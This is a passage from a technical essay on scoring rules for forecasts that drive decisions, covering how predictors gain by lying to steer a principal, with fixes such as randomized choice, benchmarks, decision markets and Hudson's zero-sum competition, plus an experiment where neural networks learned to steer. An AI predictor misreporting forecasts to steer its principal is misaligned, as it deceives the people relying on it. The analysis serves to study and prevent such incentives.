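| Brier | −0.5 | −0.9 | A |
| Spherical | 0.707 | 0.316 | A |
| Squared error | −2,500 | −8.25 | B |
| Ranked probability | −25 | −1.65 | B |

The log, Brier and spherical rules score the gamble higher because it has two possible outcomes and the mailing has ten. These scores don't depend on how far apart the outcomes are, as with the couriers' delivery days. If the gamble sold 50 or 51 units instead of 0 or 100, its log, Brier and spherical scores would stay the same, but its squared-error and ranked scores would rise to −0.25.

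Hudson's phrase "lower variance action" is therefore accurate for yes-or-no outcomes but can be wrong for numerical ones. The log, Brier and spherical rules reward having few likely outcomes, however far apart they are. Squared error rewards low variance. The ranked score rewards outcomes that are close together on average, which usually, but not always, means low variance. For example, a campaign that sells 100 units 1 percent of the time and otherwise nothing has a variance of 99, while one that sells 0 or 10 units with equal chance has a variance of 25. The first has the higher variance but the better expected ranked score, −0.99 against −2.5.

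Which kind of scoring rule does more harm depends on the firm's options. Here the firm should choose the mailing, but a predictor with a log score would lie to get it to make the bid. The firm would then sell only half a unit less on average, but it would take on a large risk. If the order were for 110 units, the bid would be the better choice, with average sales of 55. The predictor with a log score would then be honest, while one with a ranked score would gain 25.85 points by talking the firm out of the bid.

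*Ordering univariate distributions by entropy and variance* (Ebrahimi, Maasoumi and Soofi, 1999) concludes that there is no universal relation between the two orderings. It relates both to a stronger condition called dispersion ordering. One distribution is less dispersed than another if any two of its percentiles are at most as far apart as the same two percentiles of the other. For smooth distributions, the less dispersed one has both the lower variance and the lower entropy, and all five rules favor it. Any two bell curves can be ordered this way, since every gap between percentiles is proportional to σ. The bid and the mailing can't, because the 10th and 40th percentiles are both 0 for the bid and three units apart for the mailing, but the 45th and 55th are 100 units apart for the bid and one unit apart for the mailing.

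### Scores that register distance

A score is sensitive to distance if it always improves when probability moves towards the outcome that occurs. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) traces this definition to Staël von Holstein in 1970 and the ranked probability score to Epstein in 1969.

*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) illustrates the property with three forecasts of a wind farm's output, divided into five intervals. All three give 60 percent to the middle interval, which turns out to be correct. The first forecaster spreads the other 40 percent evenly, the second puts it on the two neighboring intervals, and the third puts it on the two extremes. The quadratic score, which is the Brier score plus 1, gives the first forecaster 0.8 and the other two 0.76. The ranked scores are −0.10, −0.08 and −0.16 respectively, so the second forecaster scores best and the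 third worst.

Not everyone thinks a score should register distance. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects that the CRPS favors outcomes near the median of the forecast, however little probability the forecast gave them. The bid for 100 units is an extreme case. If the firm somehow sold 50 units, which the forecast had ruled out, the CRPS would be −25, the same as for 0 or 100. Under squared error, 50 would earn the best possible score. The other three rules would score 50 worse than 0 or 100. The log score would be minus infinity, the Brier score would be −1.5 instead of −0.5, and the spherical score would be 0 instead of 0.707.

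This weakness matters when the firm already knows one campaign well. Suppose it knows that the first campaign in the bell-curve example sells 120 units on average, with a standard deviation of 20. To steer the firm to the 80-unit campaign, the predictor must claim that this campaign will sell more than 120 on average. Under squared error, that claim has an expected score of about −1,604, compared with −400 for an honest forecast, so the predictor tells the truth. It would lie only if the alternative's mean were within about 20 units of 120.

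Under the CRPS, the predictor can raise the mean with a much smaller penalty. It forecasts the 80-unit campaign accurately except for an added 1 percent chance of selling 4,100 units. This raises expected sales to just over 120, and the firm switches campaigns. The false 1 percent lowers the predictor's score by about 0.4 points under the CRPS and 0.01 under the log rule, a small fraction of the 10.2 and 2.3 points it gains from the more predictable campaign. A firm that acts on the mean is therefore safer if it scores the mean, or if it disregards very unlikely, very large sales.

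If the firm can run the chosen campaign more than once, it can also remove the reward for predictability from the CRPS. Boeken and colleagues do this for the energy score, which is the CRPS when the outcome is a single number. With two independent runs, the firm averages the two CRPS penalties and subtracts half the distance between the two sales figures. For an honest normal forecast, the expected penalty and the expected half-distance are both σ/√π, so the expected total is zero for every campaign. As with their corrected Brier score, the predictor then has no reason to steer, but it also has no reason to be truthful about the rejected campaign.

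### Forecasters who control the results

A forecaster who also runs the campaign can improve an accuracy score without steering the choice, for example by learning more about the market. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* emphasizes that such rules reward expertise as well as honesty, and studies when they lead an expert to gather the right amount of information. The principal benefits when the forecaster learns more, and the reward for learning depends on the same property of G that rewards steering.

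The forecaster can also adjust the results afterwards. Suppose the manager of the 120-unit campaign can move up to 10 orders between this quarter and the next. Moving orders to bring sales closer to the forecast cuts the expected squared error from 400 to about 168 without changing average sales. The 80-unit campaign's error falls from 4 to almost zero, so the gain from steering drops from 396 to about 168. This weakens the motive to lie about the campaigns but doesn't remove it.

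If the manager can turn customers away but can't find new ones, the damage is greater. The manager could forecast 80 units for the 120-unit campaign and stop selling at 80. The campaign reaches 80 units 98 percent of the time, and the expected squared error is only 2.3. The firm loses about 40 sales even though it chose the right campaign.

*Compensation Schemes for Salespersons Who Forecast Demand* looks for pay schemes that prevent this kind of behavior. It shows that, under a condition on the possible forecasts, a firm can get salespeople to reveal how good they are at forecasting and selling, and to put in the right effort. The model includes the cost of matching supply to demand, which depends on forecast accuracy. Predictable sales are therefore valuable to the firm itself, which can allow for this when it compares campaigns.

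Some of the research on real managers concerns adjustments made after the forecast. Kasznik studies managers who publish forecasts of their company's annual earnings and may fear lawsuits or a reputation for inaccuracy if they miss. He hypothesizes that they use accounting decisions to move reported earnings toward the forecast, raising them when they would otherwise fall short and lowering them when they would otherwise exceed it. He expects managers to do this more when a forecast error would harm them more, and thinks overestimates probably harm them more than underestimates. The study does not test whether managers choose predictable projects or give false forecasts to get projects chosen.

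In the field experiment *Rationalizing entrepreneurs' forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2022) asked 7,463 American entrepreneurs to forecast their sales and checked the forecasts against a payment company's records. Before any intervention, only 13 percent could forecast the next three months' sales to within 10 percent. Bias, the tendency to err in one direction, accounted for 7.3 percent of the mean squared error, and noise for the other 92.7 percent. The researchers then offered rewards for accuracy, randomly varying the amount up to $400. Larger rewards significantly reduced the bias but had no effect on the noise.

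If the entrepreneurs had chosen safer plans or moved sales between quarters to suit their forecasts, their results should have become less noisy relative to those forecasts. The experiment therefore gives no sign that they changed their businesses in this way. In a later version covering over 6,000 firms and ten rounds of forecasts, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) found in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* that incentives modestly improved accuracy in the same round but not in later ones.

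This is only weak evidence against steering. Most owners would lose far more than the $400 prize by turning away customers, and unlike the predictor in the model, they care about their sales. They were also forecasting for their own firms, so there was no separate principal to mislead with a false forecast.

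## Choosing partly at random

The predictor in the sales examples could lie about the better campaign because the firm never ran it. If the firm sometimes ran a campaign with a worse forecast, it could check that forecast too. Suppose the principal follows the max rule with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. With two actions, it takes the one with the better forecast with probability 1 − ε/2 and the other with probability ε/2.

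According to Chen and Kash, Othman and Sandholm left open how to score forecasts when the principal randomizes. With an ordinary score, choosing at random a small share of the time does little to make the predictor honest.

### How much randomness honesty needs

Take the menu with success chances of 50 and 25 percent and the Brier score. A simple lie is to report the true 25 percent for action 2 and just under 25 percent for action 1. The principal then takes action 2 more often than it would after honest reports, by a margin of 1 − ε, and each such switch adds 0.125 to the expected score. But the principal still takes action 1 with probability ε/2, and the false forecast then loses 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. The steering gain is therefore

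0.125(1 − ε) − 0.125 × ε/2 = 0.125 − 0.1875ε,

which stays positive until ε reaches two thirds.

The predictor can do better by moving both reports to nearly the same figure, with action 2 a hair ahead. It is then in effect forecasting success without regard to which action the principal takes. The best common figure is the overall chance of success under the lie, 0.25 + 0.125ε, and its expected score is G at that figure. The lie pays as long as

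G(0.25 + 0.125ε) > (1 − ε/2)G(0.5) + (ε/2)G(0.25).

Under the Brier rule this simplifies to ε² − 6ε + 4 > 0, so lying improves the forecaster's expected score when ε is below 3 − √5, or about 0.76. The other rules give similar thresholds.

| Rule | Simple lie pays until ε is | Best lie pays until ε is |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Brier | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Spherical | 0.69 | 0.78 |

If the principal chooses at random 10 percent of the time, the predictor reports about 26 percent for both actions, and its Brier gain falls only from 0.125 to 0.107. The principal succeeds 26 percent of the time. Its success rate rises slowly with ε, the share of random choices, then jumps from 35 to 40 percent at the threshold where the predictor becomes honest, and declines to 37.5 percent when every choice is random. The method's highest success rate is therefore 40 percent, only slightly better than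 ignoring the forecasts and tossing a coin.

Random choices help an auditor. With ε at 10 percent, the principal would take action 1 about 50 times in 1,000 decisions and see about 25 successes, compared with the 13 that the forecasts implied. It could then stop trusting the predictor, although the average score would still favor lying.

The threshold depends on the menu. For a better action that succeeds with probability q₁ and a worse one with probability q₂, the Brier threshold is

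ε = 1 + 2k − √(1 + 4k²), where k = (1 − q₁ − q₂)/(q₁ − q₂).

| Chances of success | Best lie pays until ε is | Success rate just above that ε | Success rate by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 5% | 0.11 | 85% | 47.5% |
| 60% and 30% | 0.46 | 53% | 45% |
| 60% and 5% | 0.65 | 42% | 32.5% |
| 50% and 25% | 0.76 | 40% | 37.5% |
| 20% and 10% | 0.96 | 15.2% | 15% |

The investor with the two start-ups, in the last row, would have to choose almost entirely at random. As both chances of success shrink, the threshold approaches 1, so no fixed ε below 1 keeps the predictor honest on every menu. The principal also can't set ε to suit the menu, because that would require knowing the chances the principal is asking about.

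### Dividing the score by the probability of the action

Under an ordinary score, each forecast counts in proportion to how often the principal takes the action. On the menu of 50 and 25 percent, honesty beats the best lie only if the rejected action counts at least 62 percent as much as the favored one. Chen and colleagues make all actions count equally by dividing the score by the probability with which the principal took the action. Write r(a) for that probability. The expected total, with sums over every action on the menu, is

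Σ r(a) × S(p(a), q(a))/r(a) = Σ S(p(a), q(a))

= Σ G(q(a)) − Σ d(p(a), q(a)).

The probabilities cancel. The first sum in the second line depends only on the outcomes each action would lead to, so the predictor can't change it by influencing which action is chosen. Its reports affect only the divergences, which are all zero if it is honest about every action.

In the example, honest forecasts have an expected total of −0.5 − 0.375 = −0.875. The simple lie has an expected total of −0.625 − 0.375 = −1. These totals are the same for any ε above zero, so a random share of 1 percent deters the lie as effectively as one of 76 percent.

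Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded than others, students will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing its mark by that chance, so that a student's expected grade is the same as if every question had been graded.

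In an example from Boeken and colleagues, the principal tossed a coin a third of the time, and the predictor still gained by reporting 40 percent for both actions. Dividing the score by the probability of the action taken removes that gain, because those reports then have an expected total of −0.94, which is worse than the −0.875 from honest reports. The coin toss is still necessary, because a principal that always takes the action the rule selects divides by 1, which leaves the score unchanged.

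The predictor no longer needs to know the decision rule. According to Chen and colleagues, the principal can read the forecasts first, choose any lottery that gives every action a chance, and then score accordingly. The predictor only has to believe that the principal will do so.

Other scores work too, and Chen and colleagues characterize them all. An ordinary proper rule comes from a convex function of one forecast. Here G is a strictly convex function of the whole table of forecasts, P, which has a row for each action. If the principal takes action a and sees outcome i, the score is

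G(P) − G'(P)·P + G'(P)[a,i]/r(a),

where G'(P) is the table of G's slopes, G'(P)[a,i] is the entry for that action and outcome, and the dot means multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the results. For a predictor whose beliefs form the table Q, the expected score is G(P) + G'(P)·(Q − P), which is the tangent formula again. The theorem says that a score makes honesty the only best choice, with an expected value that does not depend on the principal's lottery, exactly when it has this form and every action always has a positive probability. That requirement rules out deterministic choice, as before.

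There is a small exception for a single predictor: the principal may rule out an action after certain reports, provided that reports arbitrarily close to them would give every action a chance. Chen and Kash give such a rule, in which the principal takes each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success. If the reports are 50 and 25 percent, it takes action 1 two thirds of the time, and it never takes an action with a reported chance of exactly zero. The predictor's score is 2Σp − Σp² for a success and −Σp² for a failure, where p is the reported chance of success and the sums run over the actions. In the example, honest reports have an expected score of 0.3125, against 0.2225 for reporting 20 and 25 percent. The principal succeeds 41.7 percent of the time, a little more often than with the ordinary Brier score and the best choice of ε. With two actions the score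 always stays between −2 and 2, but in exchange the principal takes the worse action a third of the time in the example.

### What the division costs

A principal that sometimes chooses at random will sometimes take an action it has just learned is bad. In the intensive care example, a hospital that chose at random 1 percent of the time would give ordinary care to 5 patients in every 1,000 and cause 3.5 extra deaths on average, while a predictor that steered the hospital to ordinary care would cause 700 extra deaths. Even so, the hospital would have to withhold extra care from a few patients it knew would probably die without it. Chen and colleagues describe this requirement as "possibly noncredible". The hospital can leave out treatments it already knows are bad, since it needs no forecasts for them, so the problem arises only with treatments it learns are bad from the forecasts.

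If the principal doesn't honor the lottery, the incentive to steer returns. Suppose, on the menu of 50 and 25 percent, it announces a 5 percent chance of taking the rejected action but carries out only one in five of those draws. It still divides scores by 0.95 and 0.05, although the true probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The expected score is then −0.596 for honest reports and −0.516 for the simple lie. To keep the predictor honest, the principal would have to carry out at least 63 percent of the draws that select the rejected action.

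The principal must also know the probability of each action. A principal that chooses with a random number generator knows these probabilities, but a traffic forecaster can't say in advance how likely a driver is to take Route A. Boeken and colleagues note that the principal could use an estimate instead if the resulting score were right on average, but that it is unclear whether such an estimate exists.

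The weighted scores have the right average but vary widely. If ε is 1 percent, the principal takes the rejected action about once in 200 decisions and multiplies the score by 200. An honest predictor scores about −0.5 on each of the other decisions. When the principal takes the rejected action, action 2, the predictor scores −25 if it fails and −225 if it succeeds. With this much variation, an honest predictor would need about 50,000 decisions to lead one telling the simple lie by two standard errors. Anyone who picked predictors by their past scores before then would often pick the wrong one.

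Large scores also distort the reports of a risk-averse predictor, because they increase the effect of its risk aversion in proportion to their size. Suppose a predictor with constant risk aversion of a = 1 is scored by the log rule, and the principal takes action 2 once in 200 decisions. If the predictor believes the probability for that action is 25 percent, its best report is 49.9 percent. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that predictors are risk neutral.

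A principal that pays real money must also limit how much it could owe. Suppose it adds 2 to every Brier score, so that the score runs from $0 to $2, and then divides by the probability with which it chose the action. Adding 2 raises the expected payment by $2 for each action on the menu whatever the predictor reports, so it doesn't change the predictor's incentives. But an action that the principal takes with probability r could cost it $2/r. With a budget of $1,000, it must give each rejected action at least a 0.2 percent chance, or 1.8 percent in total if it has rejected nine. Chen and colleagues show that the possible loss has no limit if an action's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Since the expected payment doesn't depend on these probabilities, they advise the principal to favor its preferred action as heavily as its budget allows.

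*Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme for markets in which many people trade on such forecasts. The scheme passes the organizer's risk to a risk-neutral third party. Such scores can also be used to train agents. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated agents that each hold part of the relevant information and learn from their scores. The agents face a repeated choice in varying circumstances and see only the result of the action taken.

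### Subtracting an estimate of the uncertainty

Dividing the score by the probability of the chosen action makes predictability irrelevant because every action then counts equally. The correction from Boeken and colleagues instead removes predictability from each action's score. Under that correction, if the principal always follows the forecasts, the predictor expects the same score whether or not it lies about the rejected action. If the principal chooses partly at random, the predictor expects a strictly better score from being honest.

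The principal collects results from several decisions with the same menu and the same forecasts. For an action it took m times, with an observed share of successes p̂, the corrected penalty is again

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1).

It then averages these figures over all decisions, so each action counts in proportion to how often the principal took it. The resulting penalty is in the single-term Brier form, which is half the size of the scores above.

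The subtraction is exactly right on average. If the true chance is q, the squared difference averages (q − p)² + q(1 − q)/m, where the second term is unwanted. The quantity p̂(1 − p̂) averages q(1 − q)(m − 1)/m, so dividing it by m − 1 gives exactly that term. With two trials of action 1 and an honest forecast of 50 percent, the results agree half the time, giving a penalty of 0.25, and differ half the time, giving −0.25, so the penalty averages zero.

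On average, only the (q − p)² terms remain, so for any ε above zero, a lie about any action the principal might take has a positive expected penalty. The principal only counts results, so it doesn't need to know the probabilities, and it never has to multiply a score by 200.

However, the correction's incentive for honesty weakens as ε shrinks. The simple lie has an expected penalty of 0.0625 × ε/2, which is about 0.0003 when ε is 1 percent. With division, the same lie loses 0.0625 on the single-term scale, however small ε is. A predictor with even a slight outside interest in the worse action would therefore lie under the correction, when division might have deterred it.

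The correction's formula is also undefined for an action tried only once, and Boeken and colleagues ask for at least two trials of every action. With ε at 1 percent, the principal would need about 950 decisions to have a 95 percent chance of taking the rejected action twice. It could leave out an action tried only once without distorting the incentive, because an honest predictor's expected penalty is zero whatever the principal leaves out. But a firm that runs one campaign a year can't use the correction, whereas division works for a single decision.

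Boeken and colleagues tested their formula on synthetic data from their coin-toss example. They compared the correct forecasts with false ones of 70 and 45 percent, for sample sizes from 2 to 46 decisions. They report 10,000 simulated datasets, although the same passage mentions 400 repetitions. The corrected Brier penalty was right on average, as the proof predicts. Two simpler estimates were wrong on average in small samples, but the error shrank as the samples grew. One used the observed shares without the correction, and the other divided the score by an estimated probability of the action.

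The simulation checks the arithmetic of the estimates but not whether they prevent steering. No simulated predictor searched for its best report. Under the test's decision rule, both the correct and the false forecasts led the principal to favor the 50 percent action.

Boeken and colleagues point out that the variance of the estimate doesn't affect the incentive, but it matters to someone judging the forecasts afterwards. The false forecasts are off by 20 percentage points for both actions, so their true penalty is 0.04. With ten trials of the 50 percent action, an honest forecast's estimated penalty has a standard deviation of 0.037, nearly as large as the false forecasts' true penalty. With 46 trials, the standard deviation is about 0.008.

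## Markets and rival forecasters: scoring against a benchmark

Boeken and colleagues remove the reward for predictability by subtracting an estimate of the uncertainty from the penalty. A principal can also subtract the score that a benchmark forecast earned on the same outcome. An outcome that is easy to predict raises both scores, so the difference no longer rewards the predictor for choosing an action with a predictable outcome. But if the benchmark is less well informed than the predictor, the predictor has a different incentive to steer.

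### A fixed benchmark

Suppose the principal already has a forecast m(a) for each action, perhaps the success rate of similar actions in the past. It pays the predictor the score of its own forecast minus the score of m(a). Splitting both expected scores in the usual way gives

S(p,q) − S(m,q) = [G(q) − d(p,q)] − [G(q) − d(m,q)] = d(m,q) − d(p,q).

G(q) cancels, which removes the advantage of a predictable outcome. An honest predictor's expected score is then d(m,q), the divergence between the benchmark and the truth, so the predictor gains most when the principal takes the action on which the benchmark is most wrong.

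The table applies this to Othman and Sandholm's two actions, which succeed 50 and 25 percent of the time, under the Brier rule.

| Benchmark for actions 1 and 2 | Honest payment, action 1 | Honest payment, action 2 | Predictor favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.125 | action 2 |
| 50% and 10% | 0 | 0.045 | action 2 |
| 50% and 25% | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 30% and 25% | 0.080 | 0 | action 1 |

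Subtracting the score of a benchmark that forecasts 50 percent for every action leaves the steering gain at 0.125, because under a symmetric rule that benchmark gets the same score whatever happens. A perfect benchmark would remove the gain, but a principal who had one would not need the predictor.

Scoring against a benchmark can even favor unpredictable actions. Suppose the benchmark correctly gives a routine procedure a 95 percent chance of success, but gives a new one 90 percent when it works only half the time. The predictor gains 0.32 points on average by getting the principal to choose the new procedure.

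A poor benchmark doesn't help the principal on average either. If the two chances of success and the two benchmark figures are all independent and uniform between 0 and 100 percent, the principal succeeds half the time, as with an ordinary score. The same symmetry explains both results, because swapping success and failure throughout leaves the benchmark's errors unchanged.

A good benchmark limits the damage from steering. If the benchmark is never wrong by more than 5 percentage points, a forecaster can gain at most 0.005 Brier points by steering. A bonus of 0.1 points for each success would deter any steering that lowered the principal's chance of success by more than 5 percentage points.

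### Decision markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents can serve as a forecast of 30 percent. Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which run one such market for each action and cancel the trades on every action the principal doesn't take. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes the scoring Hanson designed for an organizer who wants to pay traders for information. A trader who changes the forecast receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's, so each trader's benchmark is the previous trader's forecast.

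The scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel when the payments are added up, so the organizer pays the score of the final forecast minus the score of the first, however many people trade. The organizer therefore never pays twice for the same information. The organizer can run the same scheme as an ordinary market, with an algorithm that sells contracts and raises the price as people buy.

Othman and Sandholm give an example in which this goes wrong. The market prices action 1 at 0.8 and action 2 at 0.2. Their true chances of success are 0.8 and 0.75, and one trader knows this. If the trader honestly raises the price of action 2 to 0.75, the principal still takes action 1 and cancels the trade, so the trader earns nothing.

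If the trader instead pushes the price of action 2 just above 0.8, the principal takes action 2 and the trade stands. Suppose the price rises by one cent for every hundredth of a contract. The trader buys 0.6 contracts at an average price of 50 cents, for $0.30. Their expected payout is 0.6 × $0.75 = $0.45, so the trader expects to make $0.15. Under the log rule, the same move has an expected gain of 0.693 points.

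The principal loses only 5 percentage points here, but it can lose far more. With these prices, the move makes money as long as action 2 succeeds more than half the time. A trader who knew that action 2 had a 51 percent chance of success would still move the principal away from an action that succeeds 80 percent of the time, for a profit of less than a cent.

Although 0.8 is too high a price for action 2, a later trader would not profit from selling it back down to 0.75, because the principal would then return to action 1 and cancel the sale. The first trader could also have gotten action 2 chosen by pushing the price of action 1 below 0.75, but the next trader could then have profited by buying action 1 back up to 0.8.

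The example does not depend on the choice of scoring rule. Let q₁ and q₂ be the true chances, with q₁ the higher, and suppose the market already prices action 1 correctly. Pushing action 2's price from m to just above q₁ earns about

d(m,q₂) − d(q₁,q₂).

If the two actions are nearly equally good, the subtracted term is close to zero, while the other term stays positive as long as the market is wrong about action 2. Every strictly proper rule with a continuous G therefore has menus on which the forecaster gains by steering. This includes the asymmetric rule that Othman and Sandholm built for a single predictor, because it relies on G, which the benchmark cancels.

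Othman and Sandholm prove a general result of this kind for markets with unbounded pricing rules. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda for using markets in governance, describes the result as showing that a neutral, fully informed trader can gain by causing a worse outcome. It concludes that making real decisions with such markets "generally appears to be a hard problem."

### Random choice in a market

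Choosing actions partly at random and dividing each payment by the probability of the action taken also works for decision markets, for which Chen and colleagues originally designed their scores. A trader then expects the same total payment as from separate prediction markets on every action.

Wang and Pfeiffer show how to do this with contracts. A contract on an action that the principal takes with probability r pays $1/r if the principal takes the action and it succeeds, and nothing otherwise. The organizer does not refund trades on actions the principal does not take.

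Suppose a trader pays 25 cents for a contract that pays $100 if the principal takes action 2 and it succeeds. The principal takes action 2 only 1 percent of the time, and the contract pays out once in 400 decisions, so it is worth 25 cents on average. The trader can lose only the 25 cents. In a market that scored forecasts directly, the same position would cost the trader $25 if the principal took action 2 and it failed. Both versions have the same expected payment, but with contracts nobody has to collect a large debt from a losing trader. The organizer still has to be able to pay the $100.

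Random choice also helps with another objection to decision markets, which applies even if every trader is honest. A price shows what outcome traders expect if the principal takes an action, which can differ from the outcome the action would cause. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (futarchy is government by decision markets) compares this to the link between vitamin D and death rates. People with high vitamin D levels are less likely to die, but largely because they are richer, thinner and healthier.

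*Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, by Hanson, traces the problem to new information that may come out after traders set the prices and that the principal then uses to decide. *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates this with a board that must decide whether to dismiss the chief executive. Suppose an audit is equally likely to go well or badly. Whoever runs the company, the shares will be worth $100 if the audit goes well and $60 if it goes badly, and the board will dismiss the chief executive if it goes badly. Traders who know this will price the shares at $100 if the chief executive stays and $60 if not. The $40 gap suggests a brilliant chief executive, but the board's decision has no effect on what the shares are worth.

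Versions of this objection go back to at least 2015, according to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*. A principal can avoid the problem by basing the decision only on the final prices and a random draw, and dividing the payments by the probability of the action taken. Each action then counts equally in good and bad circumstances, so traders have to estimate what it would cause. But the principal can't use any information that arrives after trading closes, and a board may be unwilling to accept that restriction.

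### Two predictors who know the same things

In these markets the benchmark is the previous forecast, and the next trader has an incentive to steer the decision because they know that forecast is wrong about some actions. Hudson instead uses a rival predictor who knows as much as the first as the benchmark. Each predictor forecasts the outcome of every action and receives its own score for the action taken minus the average of its rivals' scores. With two predictors, the payments always add up to zero.

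If a predictor's rival is honest, the benchmark is exactly right about every action. The predictor's expected payment is then minus the divergence between its forecast and the true distribution, so the most it can expect is zero, whichever action the principal takes.

The principal also needs a way to choose an action when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main result, it believes the most favorable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Suppose the predictors are scored with the log rule, B is honest about the two actions that succeed 50 and 25 percent of the time, and A considers lying.

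| A's report for actions 1 and 2 | Action the principal takes | A's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | 1 | 0 |
| 20% and 25% | 1 | −0.223 |
| 50% and 51% | 2 | −0.141 |

The lie that gained a single predictor 0.131 points no longer works. A's low forecast for action 1 doesn't change the choice, because the principal believes B's forecast of 50 percent. A's false forecast is then scored against the result. A can still get the principal to choose action 2 by exaggerating that action's chances, but only with a forecast that scores worse than B's.

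Even if the principal listened only to A, A would gain nothing by lying. The principal would take action 2, for which both predictors would have forecast 25 percent, so each would have an expected score of −0.562. Both would score better than if A had forecast action 1 honestly, but the difference between their scores would be zero.

By the theorem, if there are at least two predictors and all of them know the true probabilities, it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly, meaning no predictor can gain by changing only its own reports. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would have chosen if it had known the true probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that action. The principal doesn't have to randomize, and the score can be symmetric.

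The proof begins by showing that every predictor's expected payment in equilibrium is exactly zero. An honest predictor never expects to score below its rivals' average, so each predictor can guarantee itself an expected payment of at least zero. Because the payments sum to zero, none of these expected payments can be positive.

Suppose a predictor claims an action is better than the best action really is. The principal then takes an action that at least one predictor has overstated. Some other predictor either is already honest about that action or could become honest without changing the choice, since the exaggerated forecast would still decide it. The honest predictor would outscore the one who exaggerated and have a positive expected payment, which contradicts the first step.

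The remaining possibility is that someone understates the best action's chance. Any other predictor could then report the true chance, which would be the highest forecast. The principal would take that action, and the honest predictor would again expect a positive payment. So in equilibrium nobody understates the best action or overstates a worse one enough to change the principal's choice.

Hudson also claims that only this kind of score works. According to the 2024 preprint, any symmetric score that meets the goal together with a decision rule must be zero-sum. The version published in 2025 limits the claim to symmetric scores that can meet the goal, with a suitable decision rule, for any consistent preferences the principal might have, and it allows an extra payment that depends only on the rivals' reports. Its definition of the goal also requires that honesty about an action be each predictor's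 only best report if the principal takes that action, which already excludes many alternatives.

Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, and that developers would have to build them in. That follows only for symmetric scores and a principal who doesn't randomize. The theorem doesn't cover Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule or scores divided by the probability of the action.

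### Averaging, and the actions not taken

A principal may not want to ignore the less favorable of two forecasts. Hudson shows that a principal with two predictors can average their forecasts instead, provided its preferences meet a condition that holds for anyone maximizing an expected value.

With more predictors, a shared lie can persist when their reports are averaged. Suppose six predictors all report zero for action 1 and the true 25 percent for action 2. Even if one of them reported 100 percent for action 1 and zero for action 2, the averages would be 17 and 21 percent, and the principal would still take action 2. No predictor can gain alone, so the lie is an equilibrium. Five of them acting together could report the truth about action 1, get it chosen and gain at the expense of the sixth. The Hudson preprint therefore proves the result for larger groups if predictors can cooperate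 in this way.

Nobody has a positive incentive to be truthful about an action the principal rejects, but the scheme limits how false such a forecast can be. If A's forecast for action 2 is bad enough, B can claim that action 2 succeeds slightly more than half the time, get it chosen, and still outscore A. If the true probability is 25 percent, this keeps A's forecast between about 8 and 50 percent under the log rule and between 0 and 50 percent under the Brier rule. The log rule is stricter because it penalizes extreme forecasts more heavily.

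The principal could get honest forecasts for every action without randomizing by announcing that it will take any action on which the predictors disagree, and its favorite only if they agree about everything. The only equilibrium is then for every predictor to be honest, so the principal always takes its favorite action. Hudson points out that this depends on the predictors having exactly the same knowledge. If their forecasts differ even slightly, the principal takes an action that has nothing to do with its preferences.

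Randomizing a little is more robust, and with rival forecasters the principal sacrifices less by doing it. Under mild conditions on how it randomizes, the principal can randomize only among actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth, and every forecast for those actions is still honest. A hospital would not have to withhold a treatment from patients who would probably die without it. It also wouldn't need to divide the scores by the probabilities of the actions, because each predictor's expected score is zero whichever of those actions is taken.

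The principal can also handle a menu of any length with a single comparison, instead of repeatedly halving it. They first ask one predictor, under an ordinary score, to forecast the final choice, and then compare the predicted action with all the others as a group.

### Hudson's experiment

Hudson tested the idea in the simulation described earlier, which has eight actions and eight possible outcomes. In each problem, a small neural network takes in eight numbers describing the circumstances, then forecasts the outcome of every action. The simulated principal chooses by softmax, a rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen but strongly favors those that look better.

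The models learned by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative of the log score. Normally, training adjusts a forecast only to make it more accurate for the outcome that occurred. Hudson also let the adjustment account for how the forecast changed the principal's choice, which gave the models a direct incentive to steer that choice.

One set of models trained this way with no safeguard. Two other sets trained on the difference between two scores. In the "exact" version, each model was scored against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other version, the model made two slightly different forecasts, because dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, affected each differently.

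The unprotected models described earlier became accurate on the chosen actions but not across the whole menu. Hudson explains that the process reinforces itself, because the worse the forecast for an action, the more the model gains by making sure the principal avoids it, and the less opportunity it has to learn about it. Both sets of competing models improved on both measures of accuracy, and the principal's results kept rising. The differences from the unprotected models were statistically significant.

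In a second experiment, Hudson tried to train steering out of models that had already learned it. Besides the two kinds of competition, Hudson tested removing the reward for influencing the choice, which resembles training on historical data. Competition against an exact copy worked about as well. When the two forecasts are identical, the difference in scores is zero for every action, so the model gains nothing by changing the principal's choice, and only the ordinary reward for accuracy remains.

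The version with two different forecasts reduced steering faster and further, and gave the principal better results. Its advantage over removing the reward was statistically significant, but its advantage over the exact copy was not. Hudson's preprint suggests the improvement came from the principal trying a wider range of actions during training. The published paper suggests that when the forecasts differ slightly, the more accurate one gains if the principal takes the action being forecast, which helps bring neglected actions back into use. Neither explanation has been tested separately.

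The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more competitors, trained the models on historical data first, or had the principal choose only among actions with above-median expected value.

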